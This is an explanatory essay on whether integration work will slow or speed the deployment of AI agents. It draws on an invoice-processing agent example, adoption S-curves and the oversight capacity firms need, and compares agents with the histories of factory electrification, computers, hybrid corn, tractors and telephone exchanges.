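# Integration Work and the Speed of AI Agent Deployment

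## What does it mean for integration work to slow or release AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or operating software. Before an organization benefits from an agent, people there usually have to clean up data, link software, grant permissions, train staff, redesign jobs and arrange checks. This is integration work, which economists call complementary investment. Some forecasters expect it to slow the deployment of agents for decades, as it slowed factory electrification, while others expect most of it to become unnecessary once agents can work with whatever a human employee already uses.

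### An agent in the accounts department

A mid-sized manufacturer, for example, might want an agent to process its supplier invoices. At present, a clerk opens each emailed invoice, finds the supplier in the accounting system, and compares the invoice with the purchase order (what the firm asked for) and the goods receipt (what the warehouse took in). Accountants call this comparison three-way matching. The clerk records the invoice for payment if the documents agree; otherwise, someone has to find out why they don't. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes in its documentation how an agent can take over that search. The agent looks for the correct order number, a person reviews and approves the finding, and the agent then processes the transaction.

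The agent needs access before it can do any of this. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* gives an example of what access involves. It covers the Payables Agent, an invoice agent that Microsoft sells inside its business software, Business Central. The firm must set up a mailbox for invoices, give whoever activates the agent full rights over that mailbox, arrange billing, and decide which employees will supervise the agent. The agent has its own user account, whose permissions limit it to the data and screens it needs for invoices.

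The Payables Agent also needs decent records. It uses the firm's supplier list, chart of accounts and past invoices to work out who sent an invoice and which account to charge. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, companies with little transaction history get fewer suggestions. The agent can fill in a record for a new supplier, but the record stays blocked until a person releases it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* says this is because firms usually approve a new supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, and in many places a successful audit depends on that call.

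Rules for exceptions are harder to supply, because often nobody has written them down. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can build working agents, recreates this problem. The model must build a tool that flags invoices for a person to stop and review. The instructions omit the decision rule and the examples leave out several types of fault, so the model has to get the rule from the person who asked for the tool. The researchers score the tool on 60 invoices and give 30% of the marks to the share of faulty invoices it catches, because a missed fault is the costly error in this work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) points out that accounting software enforces some rules itself but leaves most of the business logic to the agent.

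Facts can also change while the work is under way. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent must match six invoices line by line and post only those that match fully. In one variation, the testers correct a goods receipt for rejected units just as the agent first reads it, so an invoice that would have matched no longer does. In another, the system returns "submitted" when the agent posts an invoice, and only the ledger shows what happened.

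A person must therefore approve each draft the Payables Agent produces before it enters the accounts. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes a similar design. The agent cannot release payments above a threshold or change supplier records, and finance employees remain accountable for posting and payment. The paper also lists user training, monitoring and agreed categories of exception among the requirements for such a project.

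Whether the agent saves money depends on how the hours it saves compare with the hours spent on integration. Suppose, with invented figures, that the department receives 1,000 invoices a month, that a clerk needs ten minutes for each, and that checking the agent's draft takes four. The agent then saves 100 hours a month, and the department recovers 600 hours of integration work in six months, leaving aside the vendor's fees. If poor records and unwritten rules raise the checking time to nine minutes, the saving falls to about 17 hours a month and the same 600 hours take three years to recover. Integration work slows agents when the hours spent on it take this long to recover. It releases them once the records, rules and permissions are in place, because the next thousand invoices then need almost no further preparation and the department can hand over most of its work at once.

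### Software made for people, and agents that need no more than people do

Part of integration work is connecting software. Unlike most earlier automation, agents can do this through existing human interfaces, which are screens, accounts, forms, inboxes or procedures built for people rather than programs. *Anchor* (2026) presents a benchmark of 300 business tasks in which agents work in Odoo, a widely used open-source business system. The agents can reach the same orders and invoices either through a connection built for programs or through the web pages an office employee would open.

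The Payables Agent works through the screens as a user does. It reads captions and tooltips, moves from page to page, enters data, and can try to correct its entries when an error message appears. No programmer has fixed the steps in advance. Microsoft's overview claims that the agent needs "almost no setup", which is fair for software links, but the setup is light partly because the job is narrow. The same overview lists purchase order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection as features that the agent does not support, so it would enter the manufacturer's invoices but not match them to purchase orders.

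A drop-in agent would have no such limit. It is a hypothetical agent that could take over a remote worker's job with no more preparation than a new employee needs. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, described a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, goes through the same induction as a human hire, uses the company's software and completes weeks-long projects alone. Such an agent would still need the kind of preparation a new clerk gets, such as a login, an approval limit, and some weeks beside a colleague who knows which suppliers always bill for the wrong quantity.

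### From capability to output

When people say that agents can now "do" invoices, they may mean that the capability exists, that a vendor sells a product built on it, that a firm uses the product, or that output has changed. These four events can be years apart. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan assigns each stage its own kind of measure, and these measures match the four events roughly as follows.

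| Event | In the invoice case | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | An agent matches invoices correctly in a test | Benchmarks |
| A vendor sells a product | Microsoft offers the Payables Agent | Uplift studies, which compare work done with and without the tool |
| A firm uses it | The manufacturer's agent drafts real invoices | Surveys |
| Output changes | The firm produces more for each hour its staff work | Economic indicators |

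The second event dates to July 2025, when Microsoft opened a public preview of the Payables Agent for the American and British versions of its software, according to the blog post *Dynamics 365 Business Central* (2025). Microsoft now lists the agent as generally available. The date doesn't show how many invoices the agent handles. Use doesn't guarantee a change in output either, because the hours that clerks save count only when the firm gives them other work or manages with fewer clerks. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide use or measurable economic effect.

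The third event needs a finer measure, because "uses it" covers everything from a trial to complete reliance. Uptake is the share of suitable work that agents do, as distinct from the share of firms or people that have tried them. If the manufacturer has 1,000 suitable invoices a month and its agent processes 300, the firm has adopted the agent and its uptake is 30%. The two measures can differ widely. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, repeats a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% on the hours involved. These figures are a poor measure of agents today, because they are old and cover generative AI as a whole, mostly before agents for office work were on sale, but they show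 why a count of users can't substitute for uptake.

### The shape of the curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve. It rises slowly at first because few firms have tried the technology and each early user has to work out the integration alone. It speeds up as vendors package what those users learned, experienced staff move between firms, and cautious managers see competitors succeed. It levels off when the remaining work is unsuitable for the technology or belongs to firms that do not want to change.

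The 10–90% time is the number of years uptake takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, and it measures how steep the curve is. If agents end up processing 60% of all supplier invoices, it is the time they take to go from 6% to 54%. Leaving off both ends avoids disputes about who was first and whether the last holdouts will ever switch. But nobody knows the eventual level until the curve has flattened, so any 10–90% time for a technology that is still spreading is an estimate.

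Uptake counts as gradual if the 10–90% time is more than ten years, and as sudden if it is less than three. These cut-offs are a convention, and uptake that takes six years is neither. Both words describe how fast uptake rises once it begins, so it could begin late and still be sudden.

A single firm can switch far faster than the economy does. The consultancy Deloitte reports that one client moved its invoices from "low-touch" to "touchless" processing all at once instead of in phases, after an upgrade of its core business software had stabilized. Deloitte has an interest in publicizing such cases, and one client doesn't show how the typical firm behaves. Even if every firm switched this way, the economy might change slowly. Suppose 1,000 firms of equal size each go from no agent-processed invoices to all of them within one month, with their switching dates spread evenly over twenty years.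 Total uptake then rises by five percentage points a year and the 10–90% time is sixteen years, which is clearly gradual. If the switching dates were spread evenly over two and a half years instead, the 10–90% time would be two years.

So a collection of dramatic case studies is weak evidence of sudden uptake across the economy. In the example, the speed of uptake across the economy depends mainly on how far apart the firms' dates are, and each firm's date depends on when it finishes its integration work or no longer needs to do it. But slow change inside firms does limit how fast uptake can rise across the economy. If every firm follows the same S-curve and takes twelve years to go from 10% to 90%, the economy can't make that rise in three years, whatever the firms' starting dates.

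### The two forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor are the main proponents of the gradual forecast, and expect AI's transformative economic and social effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect this even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan maintain this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI's effects arrive.

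Under the sudden forecast, drop-in agents will arrive while firms are still integrating weaker systems, and these agents will need far less integration. Aschenbrenner concluded that the jump in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous", but did not say how many years it would take. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects human-level AI to be much easier to integrate into a firm than a new hire, but expects it to arrive only in a decade or two.

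### Warning time and oversight capacity

The dispute matters because governments, auditors and firms all need time to prepare for agents at scale. Warning time is the time between a signal that decision-makers could act on and the level of deployment they need to be ready for. Suppose a regulator takes uptake of 10% of the eventual level as its signal and must be ready by 90%. Its warning time is then the 10–90% time, which is more than ten years if uptake is gradual and less than three if it is sudden. Some of that time is spent collecting statistics and agreeing on what they mean, and this loss matters much more when the total is three years.

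Oversight capacity is how much agent activity people and institutions can check, correct or stop to a stated standard in a given time. It depends heavily on that standard. Microsoft caps its Payables Agent at 500 invoices a day. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking a full day's output takes 25 hours, or slightly more than three people working eight-hour days. If the standard is only a one-minute glance, one person could almost do it in a day.

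The faster uptake rises, the faster oversight capacity has to grow. Uptake grows ninefold as it goes from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. If the amount of suitable work and the checking per task stay constant, oversight capacity must also grow ninefold. Over ten years, that is about 25% a year, which a profession might achieve by training and hiring. Over three years, capacity would have to more than double every year.

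## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Much of the support for the gradual forecast comes from the history of electricity and computers. American manufacturers first ran machinery on electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. By 1987, firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years, and economists still could not find the effect in national statistics. Integration work explains part of both delays. How much it explains matters for AI agents, because some other causes of delay, such as already owning a steam engine that could run for another twenty years, may have no close equivalent in an accounts department.

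### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1880 a typical factory took its power from one steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and how one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

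The first manufacturers to use electric power replaced only the engine, with a motor that turned the same shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill's owners could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the mill floor went on as before. Replacing the engine took little integration work and brought a correspondingly small gain.

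During the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. One department could now work overtime without turning the shafts in the others. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving was worth at most 0.75% of total cost, and few owners would rebuild a factory to save so little.

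The larger gain came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a firm could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could travel through space that belts had filled. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were estimates by early users, who tend to be enthusiasts.

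Unit drive also made it worthwhile to build single-storey plants laid out in a line, with lighter walls because the structure no longer had to carry heavy shafting (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Materials moved through these plants faster and with less backtracking. This was worth far more than the savings on coal, since moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 survey cited in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025).

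Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far the motors had spread by each census and what had happened to productivity.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | Over 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
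| 1929 | About 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

If motors' share levelled off at 80% and rose evenly between censuses, it took about 26 years to go from 10% to 90% of that level. That is gradual by the convention used here but not exceptional, since *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average adoption lag across technologies at 42 years. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, made electrification the standard comparison for computers. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please* that quotes David's paper, dates the 50% mark for both motors and electric lighting to the 1920s, close to Devine's date for motors.

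The share of motors overstates how much factories had changed, because a motor turning an old line shaft counts the same as one built into a new lathe. No one collected full data on how factories arranged their motors. Devine concludes from engineering debates, machine design and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became usual only after the First World War. A count of firms that "use" agents can overstate change in the same way.

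### The surge of the 1920s

Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. Economists often prefer total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, because a firm can raise output per hour by buying more machines. David and Wright report that total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing also rose sharply, from less than 1% a year for about three decades to more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

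Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so an invention in one or two industries cannot explain the surge. Capital per unit of output, which had been rising in most industries, fell in 15 of 17. David and Wright find that capital productivity rose more where electrification had gone further, as one would expect if rearranged factories were getting more output from the same buildings and machines.

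Electrification still explains only part of the surge. Damron cites estimates that attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in total factor productivity to electricity. If that growth was 5% a year, electricity contributed 1.25 to 2.5 percentage points. David and Wright attribute much of the surge to the labor market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and the real hourly wage in industry after 1920 was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to save labor and keep experienced workers. Management was also changing. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives the example of Ford, which in five years cut the time between mining the ore and finishing the car from 14 days to 3.4. These changes happened together and each made the others more valuable, so any estimate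 of their separate contributions is rough.

### Why factories waited

The cause that economic historians stress most is that companies kept old factories that still worked. David (1990) attributes the delay in productivity gains "in large part" to the slow pace of factory electrification. He attributes that slow pace to the fact that replacing "still serviceable" plants was unprofitable. As an invented example, suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $95,000 a year to run. A new electric one costs $85,000 a year to run plus $15,000 a year to pay for its construction, or $100,000 in total. The owner of the old factory keeps it because the money that built it is already spent. A newcomer would have to pay for construction either way and chooses electricity because a new steam factory would cost $110,000 a year.

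If this reasoning is right, new firms should have electrified before old ones, and in North Carolina they did. Damron assembled reports on 714 of the state's cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. After 1915, the great majority of new mills opened with electric power. Of the 136 that entered after 1919, only 19 lacked it, and three of those had bought an existing factory.

Electricity was also expensive or unavailable. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, utilities powered 57% of motor capacity. David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum after 1914–1917, when utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. In Damron's data on other industries, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electrified than remote ones, but those 30 to 70 kilometers away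 were not. Corporations electrified more often than individual owners did, but Damron finds that most of this difference disappears among firms in the same industry with similar amounts of capital.

Even an owner with money and cheap power might have had trouble buying suitable machines. In 1901 most toolmakers still designed their products for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range for individual motors, but a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but their speed was hard to vary. Expertise was also scarce. A General Electric engineer wrote in 1926 that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions. Some utilities offered to help. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and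 do the engineering and installation for free.

Finally, firms had to reorganize the work. The best evidence that this mattered comes from comparing mills that switched entirely to electricity with mills that switched only partly. Damron first follows the same mills over time and finds that electrification raised output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that kept steam or water. Additional machinery and power explain little of the gain, and electrified mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, so the most likely explanation is a better arrangement of the work. Damron then finds that output per worker was about 11% higher in mills that relied on electricity alone than in mills without it. In mills that combined electricity with steam or water, it was about 1% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

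Damron acknowledges that this comparison is only suggestive. It does not follow individual mills through the change, and the mixed mills were larger than the others. The state's reports also did not record where the machines stood, so an all-electric mill may have kept its old layout. The result still fits Devine's account, in which adding a motor to old shafting changed little.

None of these sources estimates what percentage of the delay was due to reorganization. David's 1990 paper attributes most of the delay to the continued use of old plant and equipment that still worked. David and Wright do the same for the years before the 1920s, and attribute a smaller part to the supply of power. Devine discusses old equipment, machine design and the late growth of utilities, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Damron emphasizes old plant, the grid and finance, and treats reorganization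 mainly as the source of the productivity gain.

The need to reorganize did lengthen the delay indirectly, because old buildings were an obstacle only insofar as motors couldn't deliver their full benefit there. But existing buildings and equipment can slow a technology's spread even when no reorganization is needed. Steam had earlier replaced water power without a comparable change inside the factory, yet work by Hornbeck and colleagues, cited by Damron, shows that it also spread slowly, partly because owners had already invested in water power. Electrification is therefore weaker evidence that reorganization alone causes delay than its frequent use in arguments about AI suggests. An office that adopts agents has no drive shafts to scrap, but expensive software and long contracts can slow it in a similar way.

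### Computers and the inventions of their users

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the "productivity paradox". *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. The slowdown began well before the personal computer, so the puzzle was mainly why computers had not reversed it.

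David groups the explanations for the apparent lack of productivity gains into three kinds: the statistics might be missing the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold the machines, or the gains might be real but slow to arrive. He defends the third, arguing that the necessary plant, skills, organizations and rules typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. His earlier paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, concedes that the analogy with electricity would have many limitations "were it to be interpreted very literally". Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find that American users adopted electricity more broadly than computers and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

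Another explanation, which doesn't depend on reorganization, is that computers were improving fast but were still too small a part of the nation's capital to do much for the whole economy. The economist Daniel Sichel calculated that computer hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to American growth between 1987 and 1993. David accepts that this may be valid but points out that it doesn't explain why productivity growth collapsed.

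The evidence for reorganization is stronger at the level of individual firms. Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein, in *Technical Progress and Co-Invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), studied the move from mainframes to networks of smaller machines. The new hardware was cheaper, but to use it, a business's staff had to rewrite programs and work out new ways of using the information, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call co-invention. Organizations with simple technical uses moved early, while those that ran complicated business systems on their mainframes tended to wait. A vendor could not do the co-invention once for everyone, because each customer's systems and procedures were different.

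A distributor might first computerize its orders by having clerks type in salespeople's paper forms while the warehouse keeps its own card index. This is like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old line shaft. The large saving comes when salespeople enter orders directly and the warehouse works from the same record. To get there, the firm has to change several people's jobs, decide who may alter an order, and discard the card index.

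Such changes should make the return to computers grow with time. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested for this in *Computing Productivity* (2003) by comparing growth in computer capital with growth in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed about as much as their cost would predict over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. If computers raised productivity without such changes, the length of the comparison should make little difference.

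Some of the increase may be a statistical artifact, because errors in measuring a firm's computers obscure one-year changes more than seven-year changes. The long-run contribution also includes the payoff from reorganization, which the firms paid for separately. The figure therefore doesn't show that a dollar spent on computers alone eventually returned five times the normal amount.

### A J-curve in numbers

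Reorganization can also distort productivity statistics. When employees spend a month redesigning a process, their wages count as a cost, but the new process usually isn't recorded as an asset. Measured productivity falls while firms are building such assets and rises when they begin to use them. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern after its shape on a graph.

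A hypothetical firm with 100 workers illustrates both halves of the curve. Each worker makes one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around a new technology. Each of the ten creates one unit of know-how a year, worth as much as one unit of goods. Starting the year after it is created, each unit of know-how adds a quarter of a unit of goods annually, and it does not wear out.

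| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Know-how at start of year | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

A statistician who counts only goods and workers sees productivity fall 10% in year 2, recover slightly in year 3 and jump 13.5% in year 4. The last column also counts know-how, both as an output and as an input. In year 3, the firm produces 92.5 units of goods and 10 of know-how, or 102.5 in all. It uses 100 units of labor and 2.5 units of services from the know-how it already has, also 102.5 in all. Output relative to all inputs is the same every year. Measured productivity falls at first because the know-how the firm produces isn't counted as output, then rises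 when the firm uses that know-how as an uncounted input.

From year 4, however, the same 100 workers make 105 units a year, and the five additional units are a real gain for customers and national income. The firm gave up 17.5 units in years 2 and 3, so it breaks even halfway through year 7.

In the example, measured productivity in year 2 would also have been 90 if the redesign had been worthless. A disappointing figure could therefore precede a surge or reflect a failed project, so anyone who invokes the J-curve needs separate evidence that the hidden assets exist. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson look for it in the stock market. If investors value a firm's computer capital at much more than it cost, they treat the excess as a sign of know-how that the accounts omit. After adjusting for such assets tied to computer hardware and software, they estimate that total factor productivity was 15.9%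 above the official level at the end of 2017. The estimate depends on how well share prices reflect the value of these assets, and investors are sometimes too optimistic.

### French cotton mills

Evidence on computers rarely shows which firms reorganized, so it is hard to separate learning to use a machine from learning to arrange the work around it. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) describes a case in which the two are easier to separate. Before mechanization, French cotton spinners worked at home. The new machines needed water power and close supervision, so entrepreneurs had to bring workers into factories. There was no standard design for such a factory, so owners had to decide where to put each machine, how to carry power through several floors, how to keep vibration from damaging the walls, and how to pay people whose pace now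 depended on the whole production line.

The researchers collected records of individual plants from French surveys taken around 1800 and in the 1840s. They compared cotton spinning with metallurgy and paper milling, which also received new technology from Britain but had operated in plants for centuries. Papermakers, for instance, could install a paper-forming machine by rebuilding only two sections of a mill.

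After mechanization had begun, productivity in mechanized cotton plants rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840, or about 1.8% a year. In 1806 the gap between the most and least productive plants was very wide. By 1840 the least productive were largely gone, mostly because they had closed and better ones had opened. Productivity also rose by 68% in metallurgy and 33% in paper milling, so large gains did not require reorganization, but in those industries weak and strong plants improved together.

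Cotton entrepreneurs seem to have been learning how to organize a factory as well as how to run the machines. Early mills varied almost at random in their number of floors and in how square they were, while later ones settled on similar designs. In the early period, newer mills outperformed older ones even after adjusting for their newer machinery. If experience with the machines had been the main advantage, the older mills should have led. Mills near highly productive neighbors also did better, as would happen if owners copied one another or hired the same engineers. This pattern did not appear in metallurgy or paper.

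The French case fills a gap in the evidence from electrification because cotton entrepreneurs had no old factories to protect and local workshops could already build the machines, yet good practice still took decades to spread. The comparison covers only one industry that had to reorganize and two that did not, so something else about cotton could explain part of the difference. The researchers tested several alternative explanations, including location, plant size and the wartime blockade of British trade, and the result held.

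In factories, computerized firms and cotton mills, the full effects of new technology came late where people had to redesign production. Economists chose to study electricity and computers partly because their effects came so late, so the two are a poor sample of technologies in general. A major new technology does not always require a redesign. French ironmasters, for example, switched from charcoal to coal by modifying or replacing furnaces and otherwise kept the organization of their works.

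## Did technologies that fitted existing arrangements spread faster?

If redesign delayed the gains from factory motors and computers, technologies that needed little redesign should have spread faster. Several did, but some that fitted existing arrangements well still took more than a decade to spread. The two closest precedents for AI agents are software that clicks through office screens and hiring office staff abroad, and neither spread suddenly.

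### How long technologies usually take

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applies a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average of 41 years.

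Newer technologies arrived sooner. In the 2026 data, the average lag is 117 years for mechanical spindles, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Part of this acceleration comes from how the researchers measure it. They count people within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they use it. Their data also end in 2023, only 14 years after 4G's launch, so the 4G average leaves out any country that will take longer than that. Some recent technologies were still slow. Solar power took 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars took 37, counting from a 1973 prototype.

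Differences between technologies account on their own for about 58% of the variation in lags, compared with about 28% for differences between countries.

These lags include the wait before a technology reaches a country at all, so they don't show how steeply uptake then rises. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites two collections of data on how long innovations took to go from 10% to 90% adoption. The average was 15 years for the 21 innovations in one collection, and most of the 265 in the other took between 15 and 30 years. Gradual uptake is therefore normal. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) finds that technologies stop following the standard logistic S-curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them, not just how many people adopt them.

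All these figures come from selected samples. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, which leaves out the failures. Histories of famous technologies, such as electricity and computers, are also selective. Vaccines and antibiotics get less attention in this debate, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) points out that both spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without significant changes in medical practice.

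The evidence from less famous innovations is more mixed. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reviews work by the economist Edwin Mansfield on twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. The time it took for half of the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Firms adopted faster when an innovation was more profitable and when it cost less relative to their assets. Mansfield also tested whether firms waited longer if the innovation would make durable equipment obsolete. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant, and twelve cases were unlikely to settle the question.

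### Hybrid corn

Farmers had to change very little to adopt hybrid corn. They planted a different seed in the same fields and harvested about 15% to 20% more. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted a separate S-curve to adoption in each American state and crop district. This distinguished when an area started, how fast its farmers switched, and what share of their land they eventually planted with hybrids.

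Starting dates varied widely. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches reports that parts of Iowa and Illinois had planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop a new strain for each locality. Good southern strains began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so farmers there had good reason to start late. Seed companies entered the densest corn country first because they could sell more there. Public research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began early, which also helps to explain why hybrids moved north faster than south.

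Farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly once suitable seed was on sale. In the fastest areas, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of corn land in about four years. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from Griliches's estimates that going from 10% to 90% adoption took between 4 and 12 years. Even the fastest areas therefore took longer than the three-year threshold for sudden uptake, although farmers had almost nothing to reorganize.

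One reason hybrid corn spread slowly is that farmers wanted to see the results for themselves. Almost no farmer in Iowa planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Each trial took at least a season, and a small gain was harder to tell apart from the effect of good weather. The gain also depended on the land, since a 20% improvement adds ten bushels an acre on a farm that used to get 50 but only four on a farm that used to get 20. Griliches found that acceptance was fastest where yields were high and farms grew a lot of corn. A technology that fits existing arrangements can still spread slowly if it isn't worth much to the people who would use it.

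Hybrid corn required a good deal of adaptation, but breeders did most of it. Each strain they developed served every farm in its area, so thousands of farmers could switch without repeating the work. Integration work slows uptake less when a supplier can do it once for many customers. Business software often doesn't allow this, as the move from mainframes to smaller computers showed.

### Tractors

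American farmers appear to have been slow to adopt tractors, which went on sale around 1910. They still kept more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractor prices were about as low in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet most farmers bought much later. One earlier study concluded that for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not.

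Manuelli and Seshadri explain the delay without assuming that farmers faced any obstacle to switching. In their model, farmers rent tractors, horses, land and labor, choosing the cheapest combination each year. Two changes determine how many tractors they use.

The price of an average tractor changed little after 1920, but the researchers' index of tractor quality more than doubled by 1955. Until the early 1930s, almost all tractors had a fixed tread, and only a later general-purpose design allowed one machine to replace all of a farm's horses. Working with horses takes more labor than working with tractors, so low wages favor horses. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread fastest.

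The model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level instead, it predicts far too few in every decade.

This is good evidence that farmers had sound reasons to wait, but it doesn't prove that switching was easy. The researchers chose some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge partly stands in for the adjustment costs the model leaves out.

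The tractor case suggests that slow adoption of agents does not by itself show that integration work is the obstacle. If firms delay because an agent makes too many mistakes or costs more than a clerk, their reasons are like those of farmers who had not bought tractors by 1925. Better or cheaper agents could then change their decision even if integration took just as much work.

### Telephone exchanges

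Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could make these connections. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross divide this history into two delays with different causes. AT&T took about thirty years to begin replacing operators with machines, partly because early machines were no better than operators and partly because almost everything else in the business was built around operators handling calls. Operators timed calls for billing, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Customers gave the name of an exchange followed by a four-digit number, so AT&T had to print letters beside the numbers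 on the dial to let them dial the name. It also had to design new handsets and directories, teach the public to dial, change its accounts and persuade regulators to approve new prices.

The two economists use a simple model to show why AT&T could not just automate the switchboard and leave the rest for later. In the model, each activity, such as billing, costs less when it uses the same kind of technology as the switchboard. To take invented numbers, suppose an activity costs 100 before any savings, a match saves 20, and automating either the activity or the switchboard saves 15.

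| What the firm automates | Calculation | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − 20 | 80 |
| The switchboard only | 100 − 15 | 85 |
| The switchboard and the activity | 100 − 15 − 15 − 20 | 50 |

Automating the switchboard alone raises the cost from 80 to 85, even if the equipment is free. Automating both activities lowers the cost to 50, but the firm then has to buy equipment for each. The firm may therefore do nothing for years, then change a great deal at once when the equipment becomes cheap or good enough. A firm considering AI agents could face the same choice if an agent that handles invoices saves little until approvals and purchasing also change.

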